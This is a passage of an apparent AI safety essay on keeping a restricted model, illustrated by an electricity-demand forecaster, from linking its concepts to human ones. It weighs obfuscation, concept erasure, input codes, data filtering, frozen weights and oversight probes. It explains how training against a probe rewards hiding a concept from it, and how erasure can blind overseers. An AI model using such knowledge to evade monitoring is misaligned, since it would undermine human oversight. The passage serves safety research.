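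Blum and colleagues argue that a model separates two languages when the language is easy to recognise and helps predict the answer. If Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often, a model can use the language to guess better before it has learned where anyone was born. Language then becomes prominent in its activations and tends to remain so. To test this, they took data with few parallel facts and added the same new facts in two ways. In one version, they spread the facts so that each city and year was equally common in both languages. In the other, they put the facts in the language where the city or year was already more common, and transfer was consistently worse.

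They also varied how easily the models could recognise the language. At first, the two languages shared no words except the names, cities and years. When the models read single letters instead of whole words, they needed several letters to tell the languages apart, and they transferred facts better. Writing one language in capitals and the other in lower case made the languages easier to tell apart again, and transfer got worse.

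Both conditions could easily hold for the electricity network. It can easily distinguish a newspaper from a list of meter readings. If staff write notices only on days when something is closed, the presence of a notice predicts low demand. The network could then lower its forecast for any notice, including one that reads "open late". Staff could remove this shortcut by also writing notices for ordinary days.

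Some facts transferred even when none were parallel, but each person, city and year still had the same name in both languages. Only the words around the names differed, so the models had thousands of anchors. By contrast, a set of meter readings and a newspaper report may have only a few numbers in common, and perhaps none that refer to the same thing.

### Working it out from a prompt

The models in these language experiments learned their connections through changes to their weights. A language model can also learn a new correspondence from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. It can use the correspondence for the rest of that text but doesn't keep it afterwards.

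In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to do this with substitution ciphers, which replace each letter of the alphabet with another. Every training prompt used a new random cipher and alternated cipher letters with the letters they stood for. The network had to supply the next real letter. There are far too many ciphers to memorise, so it had to work out each one from its prompt. It did slightly better than a simple program that remembers the pairs it has seen and fills the gaps with common English letters.

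The network had been trained on exactly this task, and the skill was narrow. Korrapati and colleagues trained another network on ciphers whose pattern repeats every 32 letters. When the pattern repeated every 20 letters instead, the network performed close to chance no matter how many examples it got.

Without known pairs, even a large language model can fail. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten languages with substitution ciphers and presented them to GPT-5.1 as newly discovered languages. In one test, which used 150 passages in five languages, they told the model to guess the original language, work out the cipher, decode the passage and translate it. Its decoded passages scored below 5 in every language on BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text from 0 to 100. The model often identified Polish correctly but couldn't decode it. For Hindi, Telugu, Turkish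 and French, it usually guessed English.

The model did better when it had anchors and only had to translate. Bafna and colleagues gave it word meanings, three sample translations and notes on grammar. Its translations into English averaged 26 on chrF, another overlap score, without this help and 42 with it, compared with 61 for the undisguised languages. Most translations were still too poor to use.

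The failed decoding is evidence against the idea that a capable model will understand any disguised text as soon as it reads some of it. It is weaker evidence about what a model could learn in training. Each prompt contained only a short passage and a few examples, and nothing corrected the model's mistakes, whereas the models with copied languages trained on hundreds of millions of tokens or more and were corrected at each one. Bafna and colleagues also allow that a model might succeed with special training, better instructions or more text. A newer model might also do better with the same prompts.

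The electricity network would be much less able than GPT-5.1 to learn these links from a prompt. Learning from a prompt takes general skills that a language model acquires from a vast range of text, and the network was trained on demand curves, which don't require those skills. It would probably have to make its first links to human concepts through training. Once it had learned a lot of language, it might add others from a prompt.

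A model can link its concepts to human ones without first being able to report on them. The electricity network would have to link the dip to the word "weekend" before it could report that it was tracking weekends, so its report could be evidence that linking had happened but couldn't be what started it. Researchers can test self-report by planting a concept in a language model's activations and asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. Even if it always answered correctly, that would be weak evidence about a restricted model, because a language model has trained on many human descriptions of noticing a thought and already has words for the planted concepts.

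### From languages to a restricted model

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they train a network on a purely technical domain, give it human text, and check whether it uses quantities it had already learned to represent what the text describes. We can therefore only infer from the language experiments how such a network would behave.

Copied languages are the most favourable case, because every word has an exact counterpart. Schäfer and colleagues treat their results as a rough upper limit for real languages with no shared symbols. The benefit was much smaller for English and French, and demand curves and newspapers have far less in common than those two languages. Most words in a newspaper have no counterpart in the electricity network, so training would have to build new concepts for them.

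But the network could link one concept without linking most of the others. The weekend is a good candidate because it produces a strong weekly pattern and affects every forecast. Training would be less likely to make the network reuse a quantity that has a weaker effect on demand. Paired data would probably help the most, since a year of daily notices with their demand curves gives the network 365 examples of how the two correspond.

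A utility could test this cheaply by training one network on demand curves, then adding bus timetables and varying the share that come with the matching week's demand, as Blum and colleagues varied their parallel facts. A second network would learn the same timetables without having trained on demand. If the first network learned them faster, and its predictions about buses got worse when engineers held the dip fixed, it would be using its old concept for the new material.

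## Whether hiding the internals can hinder the model itself, and what can

A utility that doesn't want its electricity network to link the weekend dip to the word "closed" might hope to prevent this by scrambling the network's internals. A short argument suggests that it can't:

1. Obfuscation is an exactly invertible change of internal coordinates, and the developer adjusts the weights to compensate for it.
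2. The hidden network therefore computes the same function as the original on every input.
3. A model links its concepts to human ones through the function it computes and the human-side material it receives.
4. Obfuscation changes neither of these, so it doesn't hinder linking.

The invariance proof establishes step 2. If the weights stay fixed from then on, the remaining steps seem right too, even for words that a model works out from a long prompt. The exception is a model that receives its own weight file as data, because hidden coordinates hinder it as they would hinder someone who stole the file.

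But a utility that adds a text input has to train the network further, and training changes the stored weights. Step 3 is therefore incomplete, because two networks can compute the same function with different weights.

### Further training in hidden coordinates

Gradient descent, the simplest way to train a network, calculates how fast the error rises with each weight and moves every weight downhill in proportion. Write **w** for the list of weights, *L* for the error and η for the step size. If a developer rotates the weights with a rotation *R* and the network's function stays the same, the gradient rotates along with them. The hidden network's next weights are

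$$R\mathbf{w} - \eta R\,\nabla L(\mathbf{w}) = R\big(\mathbf{w} - \eta\,\nabla L(\mathbf{w})\big),$$

which are the original network's next weights, rotated. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give this proof. The two versions still compute the same function after every step, so if one links the dip to "closed", the other does too. The utility also has to add word vectors with random starting values. If it draws them from a distribution that favours no direction, as the usual bell curve does, both versions have the same chance of linking.

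Most developers of language models use Adam instead. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so on the first step every weight moves by about the same amount. If two weights have the gradient (3, 1) and the step size is 0.01, Adam moves both by −0.01. Turning the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the gradient to about (1.41, 2.83), but Adam still moves both numbers by −0.01. In the old coordinates that step is about (−0.014, 0), so the second weight doesn't move. Gradient descent would have moved the original weights in the ratio 3 to 1 in either coordinate system.

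Reordering a model's weights only reorders Adam's steps. Flipping a weight's sign only flips its step, because Adam estimates the size of a gradient from its square, which has no sign. These are the only changes Sweeney found possible in an RMSNorm transformer whose gains are left in place, so hiding such a model this way would make no difference to its training with Adam.

#### Rotated twins

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) measured how far two versions of one network can diverge when trained with Adam. Singh copied a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer, rotated each head's queries and keys together in the copy, and trained both networks on addition modulo 47, where 40 + 10 gives 3. The two networks computed the same function at the start and received the same data in the same order. As a control, Singh trained another copy after adding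 noise of about one ten-millionth to its weights. The table shows how far apart the original and rotated networks' output scores were, relative to the size of the scores.

| Training method | Change to the twin | After 1 step | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Rotation | 0.0036 | 0.77 |
| Adam | Tiny noise | 0.0000003 | 0.000016 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Rotation | 0.0000003 | 0.00002 |
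| Adam with one shared size estimate | Rotation | 0.0000002 | 0.000004 |
| Muon | Rotation | 0.0000002 | 0.85 |
| Muon | Tiny noise | 0.0000003 | 0.87 |

With Adam, the products of the query and key matrices differed by 56% on average after training. These products don't depend on a head's coordinates, so the heads had learned to compute different things. The objection to step 3 is therefore correct, and an obfuscated network that trains with Adam can end up computing a different function from the original.

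But a different training path doesn't prevent linking. Every set of weights the original network could reach has a counterpart in the hidden coordinates that gives the same outputs, so a version that links the dip to "closed" exists in both. The rotation can only affect how easily training finds it. Singh's twins also performed about equally well. Both got roughly 40% of the held-out sums right, differing by at most 0.23 percentage points, and a pair trained on text had validation losses of 1.579 and 1.585. In the runs with Muon, another training method, the tiny noise made the twins diverge as much as the rotation did. Developers get similar differences whenever they change a random starting value, which nobody treats as protection against learning.

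Singh's twins also trained from scratch, whereas a restricted model has already finished its technical training when it is given human material. Networks seem to diverge less at that stage. Averaging the weights of two rotated twins trained from scratch on text gave a worse model, even after Singh aligned them as well as possible. Averaging did not make the model worse when the twins had shared a short early stretch of training, or when Singh made them by fine-tuning a public GPT-2.

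Maes and colleagues tested a much more drastic scrambling, in which Adam worked in randomly rotated coordinates that mixed weights from all over the network. GPT-2 trained 16% more slowly and a vision transformer 96% more slowly, but both still learned. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same unit did no harm, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Rotating a residual stream mixes only weights that enter the same unit or leave the same unit, so its effect is probably closer to that of the milder mixing.

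A rotation can change what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained small networks to separate one cluster of points from two others, a task for which the best boundary is bent. Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best one, while gradient descent learned a straight line. With the data rotated by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight line, which was worse than gradient descent's. By analogy, the electricity network might link "closed" to the dip in one coordinate system and learn a cruder rule in another.

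It would be hard to build a defence on this, because the developer can't tell in advance whether a secret rotation will make linking easier or harder. Anyone who controls the training can also make the rotation irrelevant by using gradient descent, or a version of Adam with one shared size estimate. DePavia and colleagues describe another remedy, which chooses the coordinates from the gradients and gives equivalent results under any rotation of the data.

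#### Stretching

Singh also proves that, among the paired changes to two factors that keep their product the same, only rotations and reflections always preserve the sum of the squared weights. Other invertible matrices stretch some directions and shrink others, which can also change the path of gradient descent, so obfuscation that uses them might hinder the model.

The network forecasts midday demand as 40 + 50*u*, where *u* is the dip. The developer can store the dip as *u*′ = 100*u* and change the forecast to 40 + 0.5*u*′. A Sunday now has *u*′ = 20 instead of *u* = 0.2, and the forecast is still 50. But with a factor as small as 0.5, gradient descent changes the direct route from the word to the forecast more than the route through the dip, so the network could learn that "closed" means low demand without linking the word to the dip. With Adam, stretching the dip this way would initially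 turn a 50 to 1 advantage for the route through the dip into a 1 to 2 disadvantage.

No one seems to have published a test of this as a defence. A secret matrix chosen at random would probably stretch some concepts and shrink others, making the shrunken ones easier to reuse. The developer would have to find the right concept before stretching it. Anyone who retrains the network can undo most of the stretching by rescaling the activations to equal variance. The residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer also allows only rotations and a uniform rescaling. So stretching might delay some links in a network that its developer controls, but it's a poor safeguard against someone who wants the network to make them.

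### Erasing a concept or blurring it

A developer willing to change the function can remove the dip instead of hiding it, which is called *concept erasure*. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes three linear methods. INLP fits a linear probe for the concept, removes the direction the probe reads, and repeats this with new probes. R-LACE looks for a projection that prevents an opposing probe from recovering the concept. LEACE calculates a change that prevents every linear probe from recovering the concept while distorting the activations as little as possible.

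Removing one direction **w** from the activations **z** means computing

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

With **w** = (1, 1), erasure turns both (3, 1) and (5, 3) into (1, −1). No key can reverse this, because the result is the same for both states. The later layers can't recover the lost information either, which is why erasure, unlike obfuscation, can hinder the model.

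This would make the electricity network's forecasts worse. The dip is 0.9 on five days of the week and 0.2 on the other two, averaging 0.7. If the developer fixes it at the average, the network forecasts 75 megawatts every day, which is 10 too low on a Thursday and 25 too high on a Sunday. A restricted model learned its concepts because they help with its technical task, so erasing the concepts most worth linking to human ones may also harm its performance the most.

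Erasure that does less damage to a representation may leave traces of the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear readers. It presents a gradual method that also targets nonlinear traces, and tracks how much usefulness the representation loses during erasure. The loss was smaller in more capable models, which separate their concepts better. *Inference Dynamics* adds that a concept can become nearly unreadable to linear probes and still affect decisions. The network may encode it nonlinearly, spread it over other units, or have already used it in later steps.

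Once the developer has erased the dip from one layer, the overseer's probe there gives no useful reading, even with the key. If the network still has the dip in a nonlinear form, the network can still link the dip to human material, and the overseer can no longer notice. Obfuscation alone leaves the overseer's view intact, so careless erasure could be worse.

Erasure can also remove the wrong things. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that removing "green broccoli" from an image generator left it unable to draw a green handbag, with every method tested. The erasure could be incomplete too, since models that could no longer draw a refrigerator could still draw a "large red metallic refrigerator". Erasing several objects one after another worked better than erasing them all at once.

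Removal after training may not last, either. *Deep Ignorance* compares data filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model so that its activations on unwanted text are at right angles to what they were before. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective. The electricity network would have even better conditions for relearning what was removed, because every new demand curve contains the weekly rhythm that produced the dip.

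Noise is less drastic than erasure, but it has a similar drawback. If the developer adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 to the dip, about one day in six falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between a weekday and a weekend, and the forecast shifts by a typical 17.5 megawatts. The noise also wouldn't prevent linking, because training on many notices averages it out and still moves the number for "closed" toward 0.2.

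### Disguising the inputs

Step 4 depends on the human-side material staying the same, but a developer could disguise that too. For example, the utility could replace every word in its staff notices with a secret code word before the notices reach the network.

A fixed code of this kind makes no difference to a network that has never received any text. The vectors for "closed" and for its code word would both start out random, so the two words would be equally hard to learn.

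A code can hinder the model if the model already knows some of the plain words, or if the notices share symbols with the technical data. A notice that mentions "50 MW" contains a number that the network may also handle in its forecasts, and encoding the number removes that link. In the experiments with English and French, the rarer language benefited much less when the two languages shared no symbols. A code can also delay a language model that has only a prompt to work from, as when GPT-5.1 failed to decode short passages in substitution ciphers.

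With more text, a model can break the code by using the structure that coded and ordinary text share. A fixed code preserves grammar, word frequencies and the order of events. Models trained on an uneven mixture of English and a copy with different symbols connected the two without a dictionary. They didn't when the mixture was even, so a code might hold for a long time under some conditions. Paired data would make it much weaker. If a coded notice arrives every day with that day's demand, the code word for "closed" keeps appearing with low demand, and training can link the two directly.

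The utility could instead disguise the technical side by putting the 672 hourly readings in a secret order before the network trains on them. The weekly cycle in the readings would then fall in different positions from the one in normally ordered bus timetables, so the network couldn't process both with the same first layer. It could still connect them in later layers, and a daily notice could act on the dip without passing through the shuffled readings.

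A code that changes randomly with every notice would hide the regularities the network learns from. The network couldn't use such notices to link anything, but they wouldn't help its forecasts either, so the utility might as well leave them out.

### Withholding human material

Deep Ignorance provides the best evidence on leaving material out of training. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and removed text on biology that could help with weapons. They had another model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strict filter deleted every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A milder filter sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a trained classifier, which judged nearly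 half of them safe to keep. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

The filtered models kept their other abilities but scored no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when the researchers rated each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge.

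This amount of fine-tuning is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training, and the researchers concede that it isn't very large. They expect attackers to struggle mainly with getting good data, since the collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker wouldn't have that difficulty if the missing subject were people, because almost any newspaper or novel would do. Even the Wikipedia text that counted as harmless in their experiments would be human-side material for a restricted model.

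They also suspect that filtering works for precise facts that occur in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness. Information about people is spread throughout human text, so a filter that kept a model from learning it would have to remove nearly everything. This doesn't matter for the electricity network, which wasn't trained on text, but it's a serious problem for a model that is supposed to read English and know nothing about its readers.

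Filtering stopped helping when the researchers put the answer into the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well when given the right abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. The filtered models could use the abstracts because they had learned English and ordinary biology. A network trained only on demand curves couldn't read an abstract, so a stricter restriction removes both the knowledge and the general skills needed to use supplied information.

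The researchers also tried to mislead their models by adding false documents about dangerous biology. This worked no better than filtering alone and often made the filtered models score higher, perhaps because the false documents still taught them how the subject's ideas relate to each other. A developer who trained a restricted model on false material about people would run the same risk, and would also supply the human words that the restriction was meant to keep out.

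#### Davidad's test

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, proposes a much stricter standard. Developers should train an AI only on inputs that would be just as likely if octopus-like minds made of organosilicon had built it, in a universe where atoms obey the Bohr model, an early and inaccurate theory of the atom. For any input *x*, this means

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{humans built it})}{P(x \mid \text{octopuses built it})} = 1.$$

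By Bayes' rule, each input multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by this ratio. If the ratio is always 1, even a perfect reasoner learns nothing from the inputs about which minds built it. But small deviations from 1 compound. If the ratio is 1.01 for each of 1,000 independent inputs, the odds in favour of humans grow by a factor of about 21,000.

Random logic puzzles could pass the test, as could many problems in pure mathematics. Electricity demand curves fail because they dip on two days in every seven, a pattern that octopuses would be unlikely to produce. Protein structures fail because chemistry would be different in the other universe. Strictly speaking, the rules of chess fail too.

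The test therefore excludes most work that people would pay for. An AI that designs faster computer chips needs to know how present factories work, which tools are for sale and what people want from a chip. Very little of this would be the same in the octopus world. Some people think that engineering, or even economic data, is safe enough to include. This is a looser standard, and developers would have to measure how much a model can still infer under it.

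Passing the test also wouldn't prevent a model from linking its concepts to human ones later. A model trained on pure mathematics would probably have a concept of prime numbers, and its first English textbook would give it an anchor. The test controls what a model can know about people before it is exposed to human material, so it makes sense to control what it is exposed to afterwards as well.

### Fixed weights and narrow inputs

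The most direct way to prevent linking through training is to freeze the network. If the utility does this with its electricity network and restricts the input to the 672 readings, nobody can show it the word "closed". Someone could encode the word as numbers and enter them as megawatts, but the network would process them as an unusual month of demand.

Freezing the weights alone hinders a model less if it has already learned to learn from prompts. Such a model can work out how its concepts correspond to human ones within a single text, and if it can save notes and reread them, it can use that correspondence in later texts. The developer would then have to restrict the notes too.

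A frozen forecaster goes out of date, so the utility has to retrain it when more people work from home or buy electric cars. It can retrain the forecaster on new demand curves alone, but these also contain new traces of how people live.

All of this requires control of the copy. A thief can unfreeze the weights, add a text input and train on any data. Obfuscation would add little to the thief's work, because the training software can adjust the hidden weights as easily as the original ones. But since the electricity network has no language, the thief would probably find it simpler to start from a language model that already contains knowledge about people.

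### What oversight teaches the model

Rohin Shah objects to avoiding human models mainly because it rules out much of human oversight. When people oversee how a system thinks, the system is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy them. In conversation, he and Garrabrant distinguished feedback on results from feedback on the process that produced them. A physics system can get feedback on its results from measurements, but feedback on its reasoning depends on people's judgements of what good reasoning looks like, which contain a lot of information about people. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted to making up, whereas in a sales system it might add 1%. Oversight would therefore weaken the restriction most in the systems where restriction is most feasible.

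Garrabrant largely accepted this. He also thought that the dangers from human models and from poor oversight both deserved work, and that researchers were neglecting the first.

The objection applies to feedback but not to observation. An engineer who runs a probe on the electricity network learns that it tracks weekends, but the probe doesn't change the network's weights or inputs, so an overseer with the key can probe it every day for years without teaching it anything.

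That changes once the reading affects training. Suppose the engineer adds a penalty to the error whenever the probe detects a weekend. The engineer used a calendar to make the probe, so each training step now carries some information from the calendar into the weights. The penalty also rewards the network for tracking weekends in a form the probe misses, which would make the probe less trustworthy.

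Selection lies between these. If the engineer trains eight versions and keeps the one with the best reading, the choice passes on at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. A decision to keep or scrap one network passes on at most one bit. These amounts are tiny compared with what a network can absorb from thousands of penalised training steps, but they add up if the engineer selects many times.

An overseer who only wants an alarm can therefore avoid most of Shah's problem. Garrabrant's proposal to rule out all thoughts about people needs little more than an alarm, because the overseer can shut the network down when a probe detects such thoughts. Shah also wants oversight to improve how a system reasons. For that, the overseer has to train the system on human judgements, and the system will learn something about the people who made them.
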